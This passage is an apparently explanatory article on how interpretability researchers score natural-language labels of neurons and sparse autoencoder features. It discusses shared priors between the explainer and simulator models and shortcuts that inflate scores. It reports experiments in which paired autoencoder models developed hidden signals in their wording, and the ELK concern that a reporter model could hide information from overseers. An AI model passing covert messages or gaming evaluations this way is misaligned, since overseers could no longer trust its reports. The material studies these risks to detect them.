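# Shared priors between explainer and simulator models in simulation scoring of feature labels

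## How simulation scoring works

Simulation scoring is a method for grading short natural-language descriptions of the inner parts of a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through many layers of simple numerical units called neurons. Each neuron takes a value on each token, called its activation. Many neurons have activations near zero on most text and higher activations on one kind of text, such as dates or quotations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know which kind of text activates each neuron. They used to inspect neurons one at a time, which is impractical for a whole model. Even GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

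In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 describe what each neuron in another language model responds to. They then gave GPT-4 the description, without the data it was based on, and had it predict where the neuron would be active. The closer the predictions are to the neuron's actual activity, the higher the description scores.

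In the literature, the *subject model* is the network under study, here GPT-2 XL. The *explainer* model writes a description, called a *label* (many papers say "explanation"), and the *simulator* model predicts activations from that label. A *feature* is whatever the label describes, which in 2023 meant a neuron.

### Writing the label

The team first ran tens of thousands of short excerpts through the subject model, GPT-2 XL, and recorded the activation of every neuron on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the team used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, drawn at random from the model's training data, and showed the explainer the five with the highest single activation for the neuron in question. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 excerpts and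 the top 20. The five and the 20 are consistent if the team kept 20 excerpts and showed the explainer five of them, as a later adaptation of the method did.

The explainer receives these excerpts with one token per line, each with its activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. It is told that the neuron looks for some particular thing in the text and that it should summarize that thing in one sentence, without listing example words. A few worked examples come first, each showing another neuron's activations and a finished label. The explainer then completes the phrase "this neuron activates for".

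The explainer sees strongly activating excerpts, not random ones. The team had tried random excerpts, but according to Atkinson and Feucht, strongly activating ones gave better labels. This is unsurprising, since a feature's activations on a random excerpt are usually all zero.

### Turning the label into numbers

The simulator gets the label and a fresh passage. By default, OpenAI's released code also gives it the same worked examples that the explainer saw and a reminder that most activations will be 0. The passage has the same one-token-per-line layout, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

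The simulator never actually writes a number. At each "unknown" the code looks up how probable the model considers each possible next token, keeps the candidates that are whole numbers from 0 to 10, rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one, and takes the average:

$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \cdot p_t(k)$$

Here $p_t(k)$ is the rescaled probability of the number $k$ on token $t$. If the simulator puts 60% on 0, 30% on 5 and 10% on 10, the prediction is 0 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

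This average is the expected value. It is preferable to the simulator's single best guess because it distinguishes tokens where the feature certainly isn't active from tokens where it quite possibly is. The best guess in the example is 0, and since most activations are 0, the best guess would be 0 on nearly every token the simulator had any doubt about. The expected value also takes little compute, because one pass over the passage gives a prediction for every token, and no prediction can influence the next one while all the earlier slots still hold "unknown".

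The trick requires access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI's public API soon offered these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so much of the later work used a weaker simulator than the original.

### The correlation

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_i$ and the true ones $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

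The bars stand for means over all tokens in the test. A score of 1 means the predicted and true activations have a perfect positive linear relation, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative score means the predictions tend to be high where the feature's activation is low.

Take an invented feature and the sentence "Snow fell on the frozen lake", with one token per word. Two labels compete for it.

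| Token | True activation | Predicted from "words about winter weather" | Predicted from "ice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| fell | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| frozen | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| lake | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *Mean* | *2* | *3* | *2* |

For the first label, subtract the mean from each column. The true values become 6, −2, −2, −2, 2, −2 and the predictions become 4, −2, −3, −3, 5, −1. Multiplying the two lists token by token gives 24, 4, 6, 6, 10 and 2, which add up to 52. The squared deviations add up to 56 for the true values and 64 for the predictions. So

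$$r = \frac{52}{\sqrt{56 \times 64}} \approx 0.87$$

The same steps for "ice" give 24 / √(56 × 48), or about 0.46. The first label scores higher, even though its simulator ranked "frozen" above "Snow" and the feature activates more strongly on "Snow". That label does not mention snow, so the simulator's 7 on "Snow" came from its own associations with winter weather.

Correlation doesn't depend on units, so doubling all the predictions or adding 3 to each doesn't change the score. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that OpenAI's extra step of calibrating the predictions to the neuron's real scale therefore has no effect on the score, provided the fitted slope is positive.

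A real test has several passages, and the score is computed from sums over all their tokens at once, not by averaging a separate score for each passage. A simulator can therefore raise its score by finding the right words within a passage and also by predicting higher activations throughout the passages where the feature is more active.

### Which passages go into the test

Random text is a good choice for scoring labels only when there is a lot of it, because most features are rarely active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored each feature on ten fragments of 64 tokens. The same amount of random text, 640 tokens, would probably contain no strong activation except for the most common features, so a correlation computed on it would provide very little evidence about whether the label is accurate.

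Simulation scoring usually uses a top-and-random set, which mixes some of the feature's most strongly activating passages with some drawn at random. When the explainer has seen only strong activations, the two halves test different things. The top passages, which should differ from those the explainer read, test whether the label names a pattern that recurs at the feature's peaks. They are poor at detecting a label that is too broad. If a neuron responds to the names of cheeses and its label is "food", a simulator may do quite well on five passages about cheese. The random passages can expose such a label, because the simulator may predict activity where there is none. The statement of contributions in OpenAI's paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were overly broad.

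The random half may not do this job well. If none of the five random passages mentions food, the labels "food" and "names of cheeses" score about the same. Another flaw is that OpenAI's stored test sets list each neuron's five top passages first, an order that Chen could exploit without any label.

Atkinson and Feucht report a second reason for including top passages. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so no short label can cover everything they do. A test weighted towards the strongest activations gives some idea of how the method would perform if each unit had one meaning. This is worth knowing, but it means that a top-and-random score describes the feature's strongest activations, not its behaviour on ordinary text.

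### Early scores, and the checks on them

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, while over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, roughly one in three hundred, had labels that scored at least 0.8. On a sample of 400 neurons from the release, Chen finds that GPT-4's simulations average 0.160. Squaring that correlation shows that a linear fit to the predictions accounts for under 3% of the variance. Lee and colleagues re-ran the original prompts with GPT-3.5 as the simulator and got 0.12 on random neurons when GPT-4 wrote the labels and 0.10 when GPT-3.5 wrote them. Scores fell with depth in the network, fell sharply as the subject model grew, and rose slowly with the size of the explainer.

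Low averages do not tell us whether the scale itself measures anything. OpenAI's team checked it in two ways.

Steven Bills ran experiments in which paid contractors wrote their own labels and judged labels written by the model. The contractors' labels were better than GPT-4's, but still poor for the typical neuron. The more important comparison was between human judgments and the scores. Because one language model writes the label and another reads it, the two could in principle use something like a private code, with wording that helps the simulator but means nothing to a human. Atkinson and Feucht call this the steganography worry, and they report that the check came out well, since people preferred the labels that scored higher.

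This is decent evidence against a private code between the explainer and simulator, but weaker evidence that high-scoring labels are true of the neuron. Contractors and GPT-4 have much the same sense of what tends to occur together in English text, so a tidy, familiar-sounding description could appeal to both.

The other check leaves human opinion out and goes back to the subject model. In *ablation scoring* the team overwrote a neuron's true activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. If the predictions are good, the model should hardly notice the swap. As a yardstick they took the damage from a cruder swap, in which the neuron is frozen at its average value $\mu$:

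$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ is the subject model's set of next-token probabilities on text $x$, and $n{=}s(x)$ means that simulated values replace the neuron's own. AvgJSD is the average, over positions in the text, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that does only as well as the frozen average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

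The team considered this the better test, but it takes a lot of compute. They found that the plain correlation tracked it reasonably well and used the correlation for most of the work. The everyday score is therefore linked to the subject model's behaviour only indirectly, through a comparison that the team made once and that later users have mostly relied on. OpenAI also states in its summary that the labels describe only how a neuron responds to input, not its downstream effects, and that even a high-scoring label might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation.

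### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

If neurons are polysemantic, low scores are partly due to the neurons and not the labels. OpenAI's team looked for better units. They started from a random direction in a layer's activations (a weighted mix of its neurons), had the models label and simulate it, adjusted the direction to agree better with the simulation, and repeated. In layer 10, this raised the average top-and-random score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718. The increase is large, but the procedure moves the direction towards what the simulator predicts, so the two are bound to agree better at the end.

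The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the popular approach. It is a small network trained, without labels, to express the subject model's activations as a sum of a few active features chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will have one meaning, unlike a neuron, which has several.

Simulation scoring changed little when researchers applied it to sparse autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and rescaled each feature's activations to a 0 to 10 scale. For each feature, it kept the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and gave five of them to GPT-4 to write the label. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strong fragments and five random ones, and the score was the correlation between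 the simulated and actual activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats this procedure almost word for word, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still lists simulation among its metrics.

SAE features seem easier to describe than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they are much more interpretable than neurons, even after a filter that keeps only the most active neurons. That result comes from automated scoring, so any bias in the scoring carries over to it.

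An SAE may have hundreds of thousands of features, so simulating all of them is expensive. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that simulating a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, would cost $96,000. It proposed two alternative scores, at about $2,500.

In *detection*, a model reads the label and a whole passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The score measures how well these yes-or-no answers separate passages where the feature is active from passages where it is inactive.

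In *fuzzing*, the model is given a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marked tokens are active in some items and inactive in others, and the score measures how well the model's judgments distinguish the two.

EleutherAI also criticized simulation for scoring broad labels too highly. Its example is a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word stop" will predict activity on every "stop" and can still achieve a high correlation. EleutherAI acknowledged that detection and fuzzing partly share this problem, because randomly chosen counterexamples seldom include the near misses that would expose a broad label. Those two methods are cheaper to run, and the average of their scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores, which suggests that all three measure something in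 common.

In simulation scoring, one language model (the explainer) puts a pattern into words, and another (the simulator) works out what the words imply. In OpenAI's study, both were GPT-4. Nearly everything either model has learned about words comes from text that people wrote. Before seeing any data from the feature, each model already has expectations about which words belong together, what a phrase like "winter weather" covers, and what a sensible category looks like. An expectation that both models have is a *shared prior*, and the subject model had no part in it. So when the explainer and simulator succeed together, it is unclear how much of their success is evidence about the feature.

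## Three ways a shared prior can raise a score

Simulation scoring compares the simulator's predictions with activations from the subject model, which neither the explainer nor the simulator can influence. This gives it better protection against shared priors than having one language model grade another's essay, where any taste the two models share directly affects the grade. If a feature is active on commas and the explainer labels it "dragons", the score will be about zero even if the simulator interprets the label exactly as the explainer did.

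So agreement between the two models is not enough to give a wrong label a high score. The label affects the score only through the simulator's predictions, and predictions from a wrong label can match the true activations only if the wrong concept and the feature's real trigger occur on many of the same tokens in the test.

The low scores that Bills and colleagues reported suggest that this limit matters. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, so the two shared about as much background as two models can, yet their shared assumptions didn't raise the average neuron's score much. This is less reassuring about the thousand or so neurons at the top of the scale, since a neuron that happened to fit those assumptions would be among them.

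The limit also doesn't cover every wrong label. Explainers produce labels that fit the excerpts they are given, so a wrong label usually names something that does occur with the real trigger in that kind of text. The label "dragons" would score poorly for a comma feature, but no explainer would produce it.

Within these limits, a score can rise undeservedly by three routes:

- **Shared reading:** both models give the label the same unusual meaning, so it scores well with that pair and misleads other readers.
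- **Shared expectation:** the explainer names the familiar concept that the examples suggest, and the simulator fills in that concept's familiar pattern.
- **Prediction without the label:** the simulator guesses from the text, or from the way someone built the test, and the label gets the credit.

### Shared reading

Suppose a feature is active on conjunctions such as "and", "but" and "because", and the explainer labels it "bridges", meaning words that join clauses. If the simulator interprets the label the same way, it predicts activity on the conjunctions and the label scores close to 1. But a researcher who reads the label will think the feature responds to physical bridges. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) gives this kind of error as a reason to use different models as explainer and simulator.

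In the ordinary procedure, a reading like this could arise only by accident, because the explainer gets no feedback from the simulator and no reward for wording that suits it. Such accidents are probably uncommon, given that OpenAI's contractors tended to prefer the labels that scored higher.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a different case, in which the two models train together. A *verbalizer* turns the subject model's activations at one token into a passage of text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into activations. Both start as copies of the subject model, and training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed activations are close to the originals. This resembles simulation scoring, but the score drives the training, and the text describes everything active at one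 token, whereas a label describes one feature across many tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activations. They kept the text readable by first training both halves on summaries Claude had written, and by penalizing drift in the verbalizer's writing.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for private codes in small natural-language autoencoders. The experiments used artificial stories and marketplace scenes that a program had made by filling the slots of a fixed template, so Dingeto could check every claim in the verbalizer's text against the slots. Dingeto then changed one claim at a time to see whether the reconstruction got worse. If a claim is false and changing it still damages the reconstruction, the two halves of the autoencoder are using the wording as a signal.

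All five runs of standard training produced such signals. One signal was in a slot whose value came later in the text than the point where Dingeto read the activations. The subject model had not yet processed that value, so the verbalizer was using the slot to pass a message, not to describe the activations.

Dingeto then tested a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, which they would have lost if the new reconstructor were simply worse. The experiment is good evidence that an independent reader can expose a shared reading, at least in toy systems. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary labels contain one, since nobody trains the ordinary explainer and simulator as a pair.

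### Shared expectation

A label can also be perfectly clear to everyone, in its usual sense, and be wrong.

Suppose a feature is active on any four-digit number, and each number is one token. The explainer receives five excerpts from history writing, and the number in each is a year. Both "years" and "four-digit numbers" fit the excerpts.

"Years" is a reasonable label for the explainer to choose, and a careful human would probably write it too. If four out of five four-digit numbers in history writing are years, a feature for four-digit numbers would produce five examples that are all years only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while a feature for years would do so every time. The examples therefore favour the wrong label by about three to one, and "years" is also a much more familiar category.

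The simulator now applies the label "years" to 1,000 new tokens of history text. The feature is active on 50 of them, of which 40 are years and 10 are other numbers, such as the size of an army. The simulator also predicts activity on 50 tokens, which are the same 40 years plus 10 years that don't have four digits, such as the "79" in "AD 79".

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every activation and every prediction be either 0 or 1. Write $p$ for the share of tokens on which the feature is active, $q$ for the share on which the simulator predicts activity, and $b$ for the share where both hold. The Pearson correlation then becomes

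$$r = \frac{b - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

The product $pq$ is the overlap that pure chance would give. For the history text,

$$r = \frac{0.04 - 0.05 \times 0.05}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.79$$

This is slightly below 0.8, the score at which Bills and colleagues considered a label to account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour.

The next example is a catalogue of car parts. The feature is again active on 50 tokens in 1,000, but 40 of them are part numbers and only 10 are years. The simulator predicts activity on those 10 and on 40 model years written in short form, such as "98".

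| Test text | Feature active | Predicted from "years" | Both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of history | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 tokens of parts catalogue | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0.16 |
| The two combined | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.47 |

The feature, the label and the simulator are the same in every row. Only the text is different.

A simulator from another company that identifies the same tokens as years would predict activity on the same tokens and get the same two scores, 0.79 and 0.16. A researcher who ran only the history test could truthfully report that the label held up under an independent simulator. But the matching scores only show that the two simulators identify years the same way, since neither has any information about the feature itself. Testing on more history text wouldn't help either, because years and four-digit numbers would overlap just as much there.

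The label "years" is partly too narrow and partly too broad. A label that is only too broad can score almost as well. EleutherAI's "stop" feature is an example, and such features seem to exist, since Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao in their contributions statement with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. Suppose "stop" occurs 20 times in 1,000 tokens and the feature is active only on the half that follow "don't" or "won't". Half of the activations predicted from the label "the word stop" are then wrong, but the label still scores 0.70.

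A stricter test would check whether a neuron activates on all and only the text that refers to the concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took this approach and found high error rates even among the most confident GPT-4 labels, though these errors can have many causes besides a shared expectation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that when natural-language autoencoders produce false explanations, they tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might wrongly describe the text as mentioning a particular king. One plausible reason is that both halves of the autoencoder already associate that king with that dynasty, so naming him conveys the dynasty well.

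Dingeto found something similar in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, only about 2% of the changes made a detectable difference. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. The score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depended mostly on the gist.

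*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this directly. It compared the true explanation of an activation with explanations of other activations, and the true one won all 320 comparisons. It then compared the true explanation with fluent alternatives that differed only in one, two or four false claims. The true explanation won only 56% to 64% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

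Simulation scoring is probably somewhat better at catching errors of detail, because it checks predictions token by token. In the invented example, the label "years" loses points for the army sizes. But a researcher who gets a score of 0.79 doesn't know what the right label would have scored, so they can't tell whether the missing 0.21 comes from a wrong label, an inaccurate simulator or a noisy feature.

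### When the right label scores lower

The same expectations can lower the score of a correct label. Suppose someone does propose "four-digit numbers", but the simulator predicts activity on every number in the history text, including days of the month and people's ages. It does this because it processes text as tokens, not digits, and has rarely encountered a category defined by the length of a number. Its 125 predictions include all 50 true activations and 75 false positives, so the label scores 0.61.

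On the same text the wrong label scored 0.79, so anyone choosing between the two by score would keep "years". A more capable simulator would apply "four-digit numbers" properly, which would raise the correct label's score to 1 and leave "years" at 0.79. Improving the simulator can therefore put a correct label ahead of a wrong one even when it doesn't lower the wrong one's score, but only if someone has proposed the correct label.

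Bills and colleagues suggest that some neurons may represent concepts that humans don't understand or have no words for. An accurate description of such a neuron would have to be long and awkward, and the simulator would have little training in applying descriptions like it, so a short, familiar label that is right half the time could easily score higher.

User comments on Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up features and submit their own labels, hint at this. One comment reads "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". In another, the writer of a feature's top-scoring label admits that someone else's is better. These are anecdotes, and users can also be wrong about a feature, but we would expect such comments if the scoring sometimes favoured the wrong label.

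### Prediction without the label

A simulator can also predict activations moderately well without using the label. It was trained on a great deal of text, and the worked examples in its prompt show what activations usually look like. It may well predict activity on names, numbers and other content words more often than on "the" or "of".

Take the 1,000 tokens of history again, and suppose they come as ten passages of 100 tokens each. Every passage has 40 content words. As in a top-and-random set, the feature's 50 active tokens all fall in five of the passages. The simulator now ignores the label and follows a simple rule:

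| Rule | Tokens predicted active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Every content word | 400 | 0.28 |
| Every token in the five top passages | 500 | 0.23 |
| Every content word in the five top passages | 200 | 0.46 |

The scores would be the same whether the label was "years", "dragons" or blank. To follow the last two rules, the simulator would have to recognize the top passages. It might be able to if, for instance, whoever built the test had cut every top passage so that the strongest token was in the middle. Chen found that simple rules of this sort can beat real simulators.

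Only part of this is a shared prior. The explainer and the simulator presumably both expect content words to matter more than "the", but the explainer's expectation plays no role here, because the simulator would guess just as well if a human had written the label. Knowing how someone cut up the passages is not an expectation about language. The effect still belongs on the list because it raises the same score, and a researcher who sees only the score can't tell it apart from the others.

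### Which remedy could catch which route

The two usual remedies are to change the simulator and to test on passages the explainer hasn't seen. A third is the shuffled-label control, which gives the simulator another feature's label, but none of the three addresses every way a shared prior can raise a score.

| Route | Different simulator | New passages of the same kind | A different kind of text | Shuffled label |
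|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reading | Yes, if it reads the label in the ordinary sense | No | No | No |
| Shared expectation | No, if it has the same concept | No | Yes, if the concept and the trigger come apart there | No |
| Prediction without the label | Seldom, since it can guess too | Only if they remove the cue | Only if it removes the cue | Yes |

If both models take "bridges" to mean conjunctions, they will do so in any text, so testing the label on new text can't reveal the problem. A simulator that associates the word with rivers will reveal it, and a human can too, by reading the label and trying to apply it. A human can't help with the label "years", because the human also knows what a year is. Testing that label on a parts catalogue would help, because a catalogue can contain four-digit numbers that aren't years.

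The shuffled-label control fails to flag "years" for a different reason. "Years" is much better than a label taken from another feature, so it passes easily. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found the same pattern when it compared explanations. The true one beat every unrelated one but did less well against near misses. To flag "years", a control would have to compare it with a close rival such as "four-digit numbers", using text on which the two labels lead to different predictions.

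### The "human simulator" in eliciting latent knowledge

Research on AI alignment has an older version of this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second component, the *reporter*, learns to answer questions about what is really going on from cases easy enough for people to answer with confidence. The reporter could be a "direct translator", which puts into words what the predicting model has worked out, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give identical answers on every training case, so training does not favor either. They differ only when a thief tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect. The labels "years" and "four-digit numbers" are similarly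 hard to tell apart on history text, though they overlap on most cases rather than all. The analogy holds for an explainer that writes down what a person would conclude from the examples when the feature responds to something else. It fails when it comes to checking the answer, because a researcher can run the subject model on any text and read off the true activations, while Christiano and colleagues are worried about cases where people can't supply the right answer. Their "simulator" also does a different job, since it imitates a person's beliefs to produce the answers, while the simulator in simulation scoring reads a label and imitates a feature.

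The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a family of proposals that closely resembled simulation scoring. They rewarded the reporter when its answers were useful to a second AI, which in the most common version had to guess the predicting model's activations. The proposers hoped that honest answers would be the most useful. The center objected that a reporter could hide information in its choice of phrasing, or in its answers to questions where people don't know the truth.

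Some entrants proposed removing the phrasing and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could still use details that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Dingeto's autoencoder did this on a small scale when it put a code in a slot that the subject model had not yet read. The label in simulation scoring is a single sentence, which leaves much less room for this but still plenty for a word like "years".

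## How much can be scored without reading the label

A simulator makes some predictions almost regardless of the label, such as higher activations on nouns than on "the". The shuffled-label control measures how much these predictions contribute to the score by comparing a feature's activations with predictions made from another feature's label.

### Splitting a prediction in two

In the earlier example, the label "words about winter weather" scored 0.87 on the sentence "Snow fell on the frozen lake". Suppose the simulator also makes predictions for this sentence from the labels of two unrelated features, "past-tense verbs" and "bodies of water".

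| Token | True activation | "winter weather" | "past-tense verbs" | "bodies of water" | Background | Due to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| fell | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| frozen | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| lake | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | −3 |

The background column is the average of the two wrong labels' predictions. It stands for what the simulator would predict under any label (a real test would average over many more than two). The last column is the "winter weather" prediction minus the background. Writing $b_t$ for the background on token $t$ and $d_t$ for the part due to the label, the prediction is $\hat{a}_t = b_t + d_t$, and the correlation splits in the same way:

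$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{D} + \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(d_t - \bar{d})}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the usual denominator, √(56 × 64) ≈ 59.9. The numerators are 2 and 50, so the background contributes 0.03 to the score and the label contributes 0.84.

A researcher runs the control by scoring the wrong labels, without computing the background. In the example, the numerators for the wrong labels are −8 and 12, which average to 2, the same as the background's numerator. The two values match because averaging the predictions and then computing the numerator gives the same result as computing the numerators and then averaging them.

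The scores are −0.14 and 0.18, and they average 0.02 instead of 0.03 because each has its own denominator. The control is therefore an estimate, and it is very noisy for a single feature with a single wrong label. It can also be biased, overstating how much the background contributed to the real score, if wrong labels make the simulator predict values close to zero everywhere. A faint background pattern can still produce a high correlation in that case, because correlation ignores scale.

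### An earlier correction for guessing

Researchers were already subtracting what an observer could guess without an explanation before simulation scoring existed. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer a question and write an explanation of their answer. They considered an explanation useful if it helps an observer, called the simulator, predict the model's answer. They pointed out that a simulator can succeed regardless of the explanation's quality, either because the question alone makes the answer easy to guess or because the explanation restates the answer.

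For each question $x_i$ with the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ and explanation $\hat{e}_i$, they recorded whether the simulator was right with the explanation and whether it was right without it. They then sorted the questions into two groups, according to whether the simulator could also get the answer from the explanation alone ($k=1$) or not ($k=0$). The score averages the improvement within each group and then takes the mean of the two groups:

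$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i,\hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big)$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from what stands after the bar, and 0 if it doesn't.

The adjustment made a large difference on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Before it, the simulator predicted one kind of model's answers 92% of the time when given that model's explanations, and people's answers 90% of the time when given explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the gain in accuracy was 14.7 percentage points from the human explanations and −1.3 from the model's, the latter indistinguishable from zero.

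The second term in the bracket has the same function as a shuffled label. The grouping has no close counterpart in simulation scoring, because a label is one sentence covering hundreds of tokens and can't restate the activation on each of them.

Even after its correction for guessing, the adjusted score can reward an explanation that helps a simulator predict an answer but contains nothing about how the model reached it. This weakness matters for labels too. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) tested the score on deliberately bad explanations in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, which proposed a rival measure. Explanations scored 0.068 when the model writing them saw only the answer and neither of the two inputs the answer was about, compared with 0.047 when the model had access to everything.

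### What the test items give away

Shuffling the labels shows how one simulator scores without the right label. Chen also asked what anyone could score just from the way the test was built. Chen's explanation-free rules use only the positions of tokens, the marks on them and which passage they come from, not the label or the words of the text. Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if the simulator beats every such rule on the same items and drops to the rules' level or lower when the label is shuffled.

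GPT-4's simulations had an average score of 0.160 on the 400 neurons that Chen sampled from the release by Bills and colleagues. The stored test sets list the five top passages first, so Chen tried predicting 1 on every token of those five and 0 on everything else. This scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 neurons.

GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule. Chen also thought of the rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated. But the result still shows how much of the available score can be earned without picking out the right tokens. To find the upper limit for predictors that give every token in a passage the same value, Chen tested an "oracle" that predicts each passage's true average activation. It scored 0.288.

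Chen uses a standard identity to separate skill at picking passages from skill at picking tokens:

$$r = \underbrace{\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\; r_w}_{\text{within passages}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\hat{\eta}\; r_b}_{\text{between passages}}$$

The first term is the within-passage part, where $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's true mean from its true activations and its predicted mean from its predictions. The second term is the between-passage part, where $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted means. The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that the passage means account for, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

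Suppose a feature's activations are 6, 0, 0, 2 in one four-token passage and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. The passage means are 2 and 0, and the overall mean is 1. The squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 32. Replacing each activation with its passage's mean reduces that sum to 8, so $\eta^2$ = 8/32 and $\eta$ = 0.5. All three predictors below give 0 on every token of the inactive passage.

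| Prediction on the active passage | Within-passage part | Between-passage part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 4, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The prediction in the second row is highest on a token where the feature is inactive. It still scores 0.35, entirely because it identifies the right passage. It would have scored higher with the same value on every token in that passage.

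A label that gives only the general subject of the top passages can earn this kind of score. The shuffled-label control won't detect this, because another feature's label would usually point to a different subject. So the split into within-passage and between-passage parts provides information that the control can't.

Some versions of the test may measure only the between-passage part. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes its simulation metric as token-level, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per piece of text. If the pieces are whole passages, picking out the right tokens within a passage does not affect the score.

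### Marks that reveal the answer

The cues are much stronger in fuzzing, where the test items also contain marks. Chen analysed the results of 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 excerpts on which the feature is active and five on which it is inactive. Each excerpt has 17 tokens. The software cut the active excerpts around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91.3% of them.

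In the active excerpts, the strongly activating tokens are marked, so the centre token nearly always has a mark. In the inactive excerpts, a random sampler chose which tokens to mark, but the software reset it to the same starting point each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every excerpt and almost never on the centre. A rule that accepts an excerpt whenever its centre token is marked has a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and inactive excerpts) of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the labels averaged 0.838 on the same runs.

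The number of marks gives the answer away as well. Inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scores 0.969. Chen proves a general limit for rules like these. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of the marks on active and inactive items, then

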